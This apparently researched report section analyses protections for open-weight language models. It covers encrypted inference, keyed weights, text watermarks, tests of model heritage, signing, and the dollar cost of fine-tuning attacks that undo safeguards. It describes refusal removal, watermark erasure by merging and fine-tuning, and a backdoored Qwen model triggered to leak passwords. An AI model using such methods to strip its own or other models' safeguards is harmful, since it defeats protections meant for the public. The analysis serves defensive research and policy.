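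These limits probably matter less in data centres, where newer chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 have built-in enclave support. An enclave there can also protect the customer's data from the company running the machines. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep both the data and the model secret without changing the answers or adding much computation.

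A locked model could work offline if the key stayed in the chip, but the developer would then be unable to see how people used it. If anyone extracted the weights from a single chip, the result would be an open release that the developer had not chosen.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. For two numbers a and b,

decrypt(encrypt(a) ⊕ encrypt(b)) = a + b

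where ⊕ is an operation on the encrypted values. A similar operation multiplies them. Since a language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, a server can run one on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The method is slow because each encrypted number is part of a very large mathematical object, and the computer must regularly refresh these objects before it can continue.

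In the systems built so far, the server holds the weights unencrypted and the user's data is encrypted. The user gets strong privacy but is otherwise in the same position as any customer of a closed model. Casper and colleagues consider a different arrangement for partial release, in which the developer publishes encrypted weights and only the developer can encrypt inputs for them. The outputs would also be encrypted, so users would presumably need the developer to decrypt them too, and would gain neither privacy nor independence from the developer.

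Casper and colleagues put the limit for practical systems at tens of millions of parameters (another word for weights). The most capable models have hundreds of billions or more. A model with 500 billion parameters is 10,000 times as large as one with 50 million.

Prototypes from 2026 have run models well over that size limit, but too slowly for practical use. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, at just under 100 seconds per generated token. At 100 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 28 hours. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) took 25 seconds on eight H100 processors to process a 128-token prompt with the same model, before generating any of the answer.

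*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) points out that existing systems need the user's computer to take part after every token. With the system in the paper, the user can send a prompt and disconnect until the answer is ready. On the smallest version of GPT-2, it took 77 minutes to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token.

Encrypting the user's data doesn't automatically protect the model's weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system in which the user's computer helps between stages of the calculation. According to the paper, a determined user could recover the weights. The system took 1.86 hours to process one DNA sequence.

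Strong privacy also removes most of the developer's advantage in hosting the model, because a server can't filter or monitor requests it can't read.

### Publishing the weights but keeping a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) proposes publishing all the weights while making some of the model's abilities available only with a secret key. The key lists which weights to swap. Anyone can run the published weights θ, and an authorised user runs C(θ), which has the same values with about 5% of them in different positions.

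The developer has to train the model for this from the start. Pretraining updates the movable 5% of the weights only on the rearranged version, and the other weights on both versions. The public version therefore learns not to depend on the movable weights. The developer then fine-tunes only the movable weights on private material, with a penalty for any change in the public version's behaviour. Training the rearranged version at every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation.

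The method separated abilities cleanly in two small models. After private fine-tuning to follow instructions, a model with 650 million weights won more than 85% of comparisons with the key and about 15% without it on a standard test. A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 facts in a set of invented biographies with the key and none without it. With 90% of the key, it still recalled almost nothing.

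El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, and it learned nothing about the other half. This is an improvement on older methods that put a password in the prompt, because a little fine-tuning can bypass the password. But the public version learned the first half about as fast as an ordinary model did. The biographies were invented, so their facts exist nowhere else, whereas an attacker interested in virology can find papers on it. The hidden knowledge may therefore be safe while the public model remains easy to teach. Data filtering has the same weakness.

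The key is only about 13 kilobytes for the larger model and an estimated 266 kilobytes for one with 100 billion weights. That would make it easy to distribute but just as easy to leak, and a leaked key would unlock every copy already downloaded. The paper offers no cryptographic proof of security, and it reports that a weight's size partly reveals whether it belongs to the movable group.

### Looking inside a hosted model

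A developer can also keep the entire model on its servers and give outsiders more access to it. A researcher could send a text, receive the model's internal activity at chosen layers, change that activity and see how the answer changes. In Mistral 7B, this activity takes about 8 kilobytes per token and layer, so a 1,000-token document produces roughly 256 megabytes across 32 layers. For large studies, it would be easier to run the analysis on the developer's servers and send back only the results, as in the sandboxes that Özcan and colleagues propose.

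Access to internal activity might also help someone copy the model. In one of their attacks, Huang and colleagues trained copies directly on the hidden layers' activity. With the first layers of Llama2-70B hidden, this gave 22.4%, barely more than the 21.9% from ordinary answers. They also cite research showing that people can recover the weights of a model's last layer from the probabilities that some services return with each answer, so an ordinary API can leak part of a model too.

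The larger drawback for researchers is that they need the company's permission. A company can turn away critics, limit which experiments they run, or retire the version they studied, which prevents anyone from repeating the work. Qi and colleagues could attack TAR and RepNoise however they liked because the protected weights were available.

Fine-tuning services, another form of deeper access, carry risks for both providers and customers. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning through such services weakened a model's safeguards, and they consider detecting deliberately disguised training data an unsolved problem. Customers must also upload their data, and Huang and colleagues note that strict regulations prevent some healthcare organisations from doing so.

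### Which benefits of openness remain

| Design | Privacy from the developer | Offline use | Modification | Inspection | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | Weak | No | The user's layers | The user's layers and the activity sent back | No |
| Hardware lock or enclave | Good, if the chip reports nothing | Possible | Only what the lock allows | Very limited in a full enclave | Until a permission expires |
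| Homomorphic encryption of user data | Strong | No | No | No | No |
| Public weights with a secret key | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, though hidden abilities are hard to study | Yes, except for the hidden abilities |
| Research access to internals | No | No | Temporary changes | Yes, with permission | No |
| Fine-tuning service | No | No | Within the provider's rules | Little | No |

The table covers only the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into seven components, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, the standing instructions given to the model, operational control and records, and the people involved. They criticise policymakers for equating openness with open weights. The EU's AI Act, for example, relaxes some rules for models with public weights without requiring developers to open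 their datasets. Some outside researchers would benefit more from a company that kept its weights private but published its training data and misuse records than from one that offered a few layers to run on their own computers.

Casper and colleagues accept that none of the four main designs is truly open, since users can't run the whole model freely and on their own. They include split deployment, hardware locking and encryption on the assumption that these can serve as intermediate steps in a staged release.

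That reply fits some designs better than others. A developer can learn a good deal from a fine-tuning service, and from a split deployment if it reconstructs what users typed, though doing so reduces their privacy. It learns almost nothing from a locked model running offline or from encrypted requests. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche applications. One such niche might be a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service and wants a model whose weights the developer will never publish. That hospital could benefit permanently from an enclave on its own premises.

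## Tracing copies after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can learn how people use them only from public evidence, such as files on hosting sites, posted text, or a service that appears to run a copy. Researchers have developed ways to identify which model generated a text, which model a file was derived from, and whether a file is the one its developer published. Developers rarely report using these techniques, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in any of the technical reports they examined.

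### Counting altered models

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had altered with one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models altered by any method between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after late 2025, when the work became easier to automate.

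These counts are rough. 10a Labs sorted its search results with a language model, and no human checked the labels. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used different search terms and gathered 17,104 related models. The totals also include many versions of the same weights, and 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs study had only 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The growth is better evidence that models have become easy to alter than that the altered models have added much danger.

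### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a program can detect. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens are "green" at each step, and the program that picks the next token slightly favours those. Unmarked text contains green tokens only at their normal share, γ. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector computes

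z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the expected count. Suppose γ is 25% and the text has 200 tokens. About 50 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If 80 are green, z is 4.9, which would happen by chance less than once in a million texts.

Watermarking text by changing how tokens are picked works for a closed model because the company runs the program that picks them. Anyone running an open-weight model controls that program and can switch the watermark off, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

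A developer can build a watermark into the weights by training the model to imitate its own watermarked output until it favours the watermark's "green" tokens on its own. The same detector still works. Another method, GaussMark, uses a secret key to add a little random noise to some of the weights. The detector calculates which change to those weights would make a suspicious text more likely, and checks whether that change resembles the noise.

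Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the model's last layer, U, which turns its internal activity h into a score for every possible next token:

scores = (U + ΔW) · h

The added matrix ΔW raises the scores of tokens on one of several secret lists. The choice of list depends on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to lead to the same list. To test a text x, the detector compares the marked model with the original:

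score(x) = (1/T) · Σ log [ p_marked(xₜ) / p_original(xₜ) ]

Each p is the probability a model gives to token xₜ after the earlier tokens. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could work out the mark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Unlike z, this score doesn't come with an exact error probability, because its usual value on unmarked text depends on where the text came from.

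### How well the marks survive

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) tested whether several watermarks in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights could still be detected after changes that users commonly make. The table shows how many of 100 texts from each version of the model the detector recognised when set to flag 5% of unmarked texts by mistake.

| Change to the model | Mark learned by imitation | GaussMark |
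|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that compression and pruning (setting weights to zero) can make marks undetectable, but in its tests both did little damage to the marks. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, and fine-tuning did much more. None of these methods required knowing the secret key or even that the model was marked.

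Newer marks last somewhat longer. After fine-tuning their model on instructions, Bakshi and colleagues could still recognise all of its news-style texts, with 1% false alarms, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions. Longer training on web text weakened every mark they tested, though it weakened theirs the least.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) adapted TAR's idea of rehearsal from refusals to watermarks. At each training step, they merged the current model with the unwatermarked original and adjusted the weights so that the merged version kept the watermark. With one common merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

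A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't write a text. A detected mark suggests that the model or one of its descendants did, but it doesn't identify the person responsible, because every public copy carries the same mark. A developer that sends weights only to approved applicants could mark each copy differently. Meta might then have learned whose copy of LLaMA leaked in 2023, provided that nobody had removed the mark by fine-tuning.

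### Heritage inference

An altered model usually keeps most of its original weights nearly unchanged, so its weights are evidence of its origin. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if the training text is the same.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to calculate an exact probability. The units inside a layer have no natural order. If two models are independent, the first should resemble the second no more closely in its actual order than in a random one. The test measures the resemblance, shuffles the first model's units T times, and counts the k shuffles that give at least as close a match. In simplified form,

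p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

With 999 shuffles and no match as close as the real one, the p-value is 0.001. A faster version needs no shuffling and can give far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of the Llama 2 design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. One of the models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training, so evidence of descent is much harder to erase by accident than a watermark. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

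Someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat this test. A second version withstood the disguises the researchers tried, including retraining whole layers, but it doesn't give an exact probability. Neither version can detect that a developer trained a new model on an existing model's answers, because the two models share no weights. Finding that two models are related also doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a method for determining which model descends from which within a known family.

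*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) introduces a quicker check that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. The check named the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. The check can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model if the user supplies a list of possible parents. For a model mixed from three others at 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%.

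Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error such a program can make, and the program reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with" descent from another. They cite a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

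If a company runs a suspected copy behind a service, investigators can't inspect its weights and have to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the suspect's answers to random prompts match the original model's more often than unrelated models' answers do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calculates the exact probability that an independently trained model would produce evidence of copying at least as strong by chance, but the tester needs to know the order in which the original model saw its training text, which many developers don't want to disclose.

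### Signing and proof of training

Cryptographic signing shows whether a file is exactly the one its developer published. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one digit. NVIDIA, for example, lists the hashes of all a model's files and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can then check a download with public tools, such as the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing program, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025.

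A valid signature proves who signed a model's files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the model is safe or show what its developer trained it on. Someone who alters a model for their own use can ignore the broken signature, so signing mainly protects honest users from tampered copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a test in which researchers hid a trigger in a Qwen model that made it hand over a project's passwords and keys. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a trigger, which is why Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's origin before they test its behaviour.

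With proof of training, a developer would publish cryptographic evidence that it trained a model in a particular way, for example without a certain kind of data, and could keep the data private. Outsiders could then check claims about data filtering that they now have to take on trust. Casper and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for models with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens, and expect the method to be useful only in niche applications.

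### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform can label a model, restrict who downloads it, or remove it. Most altered models can be found without special techniques because their makers advertise the alteration in the name or description. Tracing would help when someone re-uploads a removed model under another name. Hashes catch exact duplicates but fail if someone compresses the file. Heritage tests can still work on compressed copies. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

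However, this identifies the original model but doesn't show whether someone has removed its refusals. Compression can change the weights more than light fine-tuning does. One fine-tuned model in the same study had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, so the program mistook it for a compressed copy. A platform would also have to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Casper and colleagues doubt that current methods can cover a whole platform, since a complete family tree would take millions of comparisons. A platform that wants to enforce its rules could instead compare each upload with a few dozen well-known models. If each check took two minutes, checking the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. Errors are a larger obstacle than computing time. If one repository in 1,000 produced a false match, 2,900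 would get the wrong label, so staff would need to review matches before removing anything.

Removing an altered model has a limited effect because other people have usually copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each altered original. Three accounts had made 52% of those copies, so a platform would achieve more by acting against the busiest copiers than against individual creators. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that account's models persist elsewhere but doesn't measure how many. The creator of one popular alteration program told NPR that he is preparing to keep the program available if platforms start removing altered models (WXXI News).

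Making altered models harder to find may still reduce casual misuse. 10a Labs found that about 30 new applications a month used such models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month did by late 2025. The rise began when the models became easier to install, several months before the number of altered models jumped.

A ban on every altered model would also affect legitimate work. Security researchers use models without refusals, and police may use them to simulate attacks. 10a Labs classified a quarter of 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A rule against models and applications built for a harmful purpose would affect fewer honest users than a rule against removing refusals, but the platform would have to use more judgment to apply it.

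### Private use and privacy

None of these methods stops private use. A person who downloads a model, alters it and never shares the result leaves nothing for a platform to scan. A watermark helps only if the model's text reaches someone who can run the detector. Tracing can support research, attribution and removal from public sites, but it can't prevent an attack planned offline.

The methods differ greatly in their effect on privacy. Signing reveals nothing about users, and a heritage test on a public file uses only what its owner has already published, though it may expose a company that hid which model its product was built on. Watermarks affect everyone who uses the model, because a mark could show an employer or a government that a person's text came from that model, even if the person ran it offline to keep that private. If only the developer can run the detector, as with OpenStamp,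 people must also send the developer any text they want to check.

False alarms are another drawback. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI, exposing those students to false accusations. Giving every recipient a differently marked copy would make leaks easier to trace, but it would also link anything a recipient publishes to that person. This loss of privacy would fall mostly on honest users, who have no reason to remove the mark, while someone planning serious misuse could weaken it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

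## What a safeguard costs to undo and how long it lasts

Tracing can't stop someone who alters a model in private, so the main obstacle for that person is the cost of the alteration. Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps or tokens, which are hard to compare with an attacker's budget. A 2026 essay about biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, converts these measurements into money and time. The *Deep Ignorance* models, whose developers had filtered their training data, withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which the essay estimates cost about $200. The essay also notes that nobody will pay more to undo a safeguard than it costs to train an equivalent model without one.

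### Is $200 the right figure?

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, so the cost estimate works out to almost $6 per processor-hour. At $3, the attack would cost about $100.

Recovering a useful dangerous capability could cost more than that, because the attack did not close the whole gap even on a proxy exam. An attacker may also need several attempts. At $200 each, 40 full runs (the number of trials in TamperBench) would cost $8,000, though stopping unpromising runs early would lower the total.

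The true figure could also be much lower. Rosati and colleagues found that after some inexpensive preparation, the filtered model learned the attack data about as well as the unfiltered one within 293 training steps. According to the essay, a safeguard has no clear breaking point, so $200 is only a rough starting value.

### The limit set by training from scratch

The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 305 million tokens, while pretraining used 550 billion, or about 1,800 times as many. At the same price per token, pretraining would cost

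$200 × 1,800 = $360,000

This is roughly the most that any safeguard on this model could cost an attacker. The real limit is probably lower, because large training runs tend to use processors more efficiently than small fine-tuning jobs. The author adds that much of the pretraining text is irrelevant to the attacker, who may need only the part that concerns the intended misuse.

But pretraining a model takes more skill and organisation than fine-tuning one, so some people who could afford it would still fail. The limit matters most for well-funded groups and for developers who train an equivalent model for their own reasons and publish it without the safeguard.

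The limit also falls over time. The essay's main example is Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose largest version has 40 billion weights and cost an estimated $10 million to train. If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, an equivalent model would cost $100,000 after 3.2 years and $10,000 after 4.8 years (the essay gives about four and six years). If they fall only 1.4-fold a year, reaching $100,000 would take almost 14 years.

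### Keeping a $10,000 attacker out for three years

Suppose an attacker has a budget B and costs fall r-fold each year. To stay out of reach for t years, a safeguard must cost at least this much to undo today:

C = B · r^t

The calculation uses a budget of $10,000 and a period of three years. The slower rate, a factor of 1.4 a year, includes only gains in hardware performance per dollar. The faster rate, 4.2, also assumes that better software cuts the computation needed to a third each year (1.4 × 3 = 4.2).

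$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The first sum is about 137 times the *Deep Ignorance* figure, and the second is about 3,700 times. The second is also twice the $360,000 it would cost to pretrain that model. If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, that pretraining would cost $10,000 in two and a half years, so even a perfect safeguard on a model of that size would last less than three years.

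The same formula gives the lifetime of a safeguard that costs C to undo today:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

Doubling the cost of undoing a safeguard therefore adds a fixed amount of time, about two years at the slower rate and less than six months at the faster one. A tenfold increase adds almost seven years at the slower rate and about 19 months at the faster one. The essay assumes the $10,000 budget and the three years, and leaves open how long defenders need.

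### How fast costs are falling

The hardware rate of 1.4 roughly matches Moore's Law, since doubling every two years means growing 1.41-fold each year. The software rate is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as software progress.

The figure of about three comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold improvement per year (range 1.8 to 5.3). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about three, based on the falling price of running open models after accounting for cheaper hardware. Estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind,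 are higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares the estimates from the Epoch study and *The Price of Progress* with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and gets halving times of 6 to 8 months for all three. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the Epoch study measured the cost of training a model and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of using one.

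Other estimates are much higher. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence points to the computation needed for a given level of ability falling several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the least computation any model has used so far to reach a given level. This is close to the right measure for the upper limit, since an attacker only needs to match an existing model. But the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and three years at that rate would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 216,000, which is hard to believe.

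The table shows how much a safeguard would have to cost an attacker today to stay above $10,000 for three years.

| Software gain per year | Combined with hardware | Cost to undo today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | $27,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | $163,000 |
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | $740,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 7.4-fold | $4 million |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | $27 million |

Using the lower rows for fine-tuning is a problem because the software estimates describe how much cheaper it becomes to train a new model. Someone attacking a published model has to work with its existing weights and can't switch to a better design or repeat pretraining on better data, which Epoch AI suspects is the source of most software progress. Better fine-tuning data and methods would help an attacker, but none of these estimates measures how quickly they improve. The more defensible target for the cost of undoing a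 safeguard is therefore $27,000, while the faster rates apply to the cost of training an equivalent model.

Software progress also helps attackers indirectly. If later models reach the same ability with fewer weights, they are cheaper to fine-tune, so the same kind of safeguard will probably cost less to undo.

The author expects costs to keep falling faster than safeguards improve, because the whole industry works on cutting costs while only a few safety teams and academics work on safeguards. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, though only part of such spending goes into efficiency.

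### Whether larger models are harder to attack

The $200 figure comes from a model with 7 billion weights, but the most dangerous models may be much larger. The author assumes that the cost of undoing a safeguard follows a power law:

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)^k

Here N is the number of weights in the model, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, and k describes how the cost grows with size. The computation needed to train on one token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so k is 1 if a large model needs the same number of fine-tuning tokens as a small one. It is above 1 if the large model needs more tokens and below 1 if it needs fewer.

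A model with 700 billion weights is 100 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Starting from $200, these are the values of k that would bring it up to the two targets:

for $27,000: k = log(137) / log(100) ≈ 1.1

for $740,000: k = log(3,700) / log(100) ≈ 1.8

For a model with 70 billion weights, k would have to be 2.1 or 3.6. A stronger safeguard would require a much smaller k. If undoing the safeguard on the 7-billion-weight version cost $10,000, a k of 0.2 or 0.9 would be enough at 700 billion weights. With the $200 safeguard and a k of exactly 1, the 700-billion-weight model would cost $20,000 to attack today, and hardware progress alone would bring that below $10,000 in about two years.

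The author knew of no published measurements of k and suspected that it might be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford's larger models did need fewer fine-tuning tokens relative to pretraining, but that doesn't settle the question, because the number of tokens can rise even as it falls as a share of pretraining.

In the DETER experiments of November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens it took to undo four methods in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. If computation per token is proportional to model size, k between the smallest and largest models was roughly 0.9 for document filtering (with or without RMU), 1.2 for token filtering and 1.8 for suppression during pretraining.

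The last figure happens to match what the harder target requires, but there are several reasons not to rely on it:

- The growth was very uneven. From each model size to the next, k was about 1.3, then 2.4, then 1.4. With only one pretraining run per size, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation is noise.
- The largest model was nine times the size of the smallest, whereas a model with 700 billion weights would be 680 times larger still.
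- Developers can't simply turn up the suppression. Beyond a certain strength, Glarou and Jaggi found that it damaged general ability with little gain in resistance, though that point came later in larger models.
- The token counts measure how well a model predicts medical papers. On medical exam questions, token filtering caught up with DETER earlier in the attack on the largest model than on the next largest, which suggests that DETER's advantage over it may shrink as models grow.

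The starting cost also matters. Undoing DETER in the largest model would cost about 20 cents at the price per unit of computation in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Even if k stayed near 1.8 up to 700 billion weights, the cost would reach only about $20,000, still short of $27,000. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish a trend for larger models or for truly hazardous abilities. Models with 1 billion weights are also too small to test whether a very capable model can reconstruct what its developer removed.

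The author concludes that researchers should give low priority to safeguards with a k of 1 or less, unless they work by some means other than cost, and should concentrate on large models. With a k of 0.9, document filtering would cost about $12,000 to undo at 700 billion weights, and hardware progress alone would bring that below $10,000 in about half a year. This supports the author's conclusion about attackers, but it is not a reason to avoid using filtering or other methods to prevent accidents.

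### What else an attacker has to pay for

To undo a safeguard, an attacker needs suitable data as well as computation. Such data may be harder to get for an actual weapon than it was for the proxy subjects in *Deep Ignorance*.

Fine-tuning a very large model also takes a lot of hardware. A common method of fine-tuning all of a model's weights uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 700 billion weights needs about 11 terabytes, or some 140 processors with 80 gigabytes each. An attacker can rent these for a few hours, and lighter methods need far less memory. But a company that rents out large clusters may ask what they are for, which is a separate obstacle from the price.

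Undoing a safeguard also takes engineering skill, but this is becoming less of a barrier because AI agents can do more and more of the work. Agents may also reduce the number of failed attempts, which would lower computing costs.

In biology, the laboratory work may deter more people than the computing bill. Someone who can pay for a laboratory, materials and trained staff can probably find another $10,000 for computing. Someone who can't afford the laboratory work is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even with a fully unlocked model. A $10,000 computing cost therefore matters mainly for people between these two groups, and it is unclear how many there are. Computing costs matter more in hacking, which requires no laboratory.

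Once one person has undone a safeguard and posted the resulting model, as people have done thousands of times on Hugging Face, anyone else can download it without repeating the work. The safeguard's strength then depends on how much the best-funded person willing to share the result can afford to spend. This is a serious weakness for refusals, which many hobbyists enjoy removing. It is probably less serious for models that lack knowledge of virology, since few people have an innocent reason to restore that knowledge and publish the result.

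### Models without the safeguard

A safeguard protects only the models that have it, and an attacker can choose among all the models that are good enough for the purpose:

attacker's cost = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, R)

Each C is the cost of undoing the safeguards on one available model, and R is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. If one suitable model has no effective safeguard, the minimum of these costs is close to zero, even if the safeguards on every other model would cost $740,000 to undo.

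Open-weight alternatives to a safeguarded model tend to appear quickly. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. GLM-5.3, due about a month later, effectively tied it on a general index of ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if Moonshot had built a perfect safeguard into Kimi K3, an attacker would have had to wait only about a month for another open-weight model of similar general ability.

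The lag between open and closed models is longer, but also measured in months. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 tests of specific skills, ranging from tasks a technically minded beginner could do to tasks that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

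The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than individual tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company.

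AISI warned that the estimate might not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest closed models, which suggested that open models had fallen further behind. GLM-5.3 then came close to the April models on some tests, so a lag of four or five months still looks about right for hacking. The lag may differ for biology, which AISI didn't test.

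These open models also had few effective safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. CAISI found a smaller difference in biology, where GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

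GLM-5.2 and its successors are already on people's computers, so even a well-protected new open model can add protection only for abilities that these older models lack.

According to the essay, there is no obvious way to get every developer to adopt a better method. Companies could agree to adopt one, or governments could require it, but a single company or country that refuses can undo much of the benefit. If a much better safeguard takes two years to develop and longer to spread, training an equivalent model may by then be cheap enough to make the safeguard irrelevant. Developers are more likely to adopt methods that cost them little, so they may accept data filtering in biology but not in computer security, where a developer that filters thoroughly risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

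### What partial adoption can still achieve

Many people who misuse a model will not compare every alternative or pay for an attack. They use whatever is popular and easy to install, and some give up when it refuses or doesn't know the answer. A simple estimate of how much casual misuse a safeguard prevents is

share prevented = a · q

where a is the share of would-be misusers whose first choice of model has the safeguard, and q is the share of those who then give up. If a is 60% and q is 50%, the safeguard prevents 30% of attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show that adoption doesn't have to be complete to help. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* likewise argues that existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks.

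How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. The damage from fraud or harassment grows roughly with the number of people doing it, so stopping 30% of them helps a good deal. In biology, a few determined people could do most of the damage. For them q is close to zero, because they have strong reasons to try another model or pay to alter the first one.

Delay can reduce that kind of harm too, if enough developers take part. Suppose open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability 4 to 7 months after closed ones, and all the open models at that level have a safeguard that lasts another year. Defenders would then have 16 to 19 months to fix the flaws instead of 4 to 7. If one of those models lacks the safeguard, defenders lose the extra year against any attacker who knows about that model.
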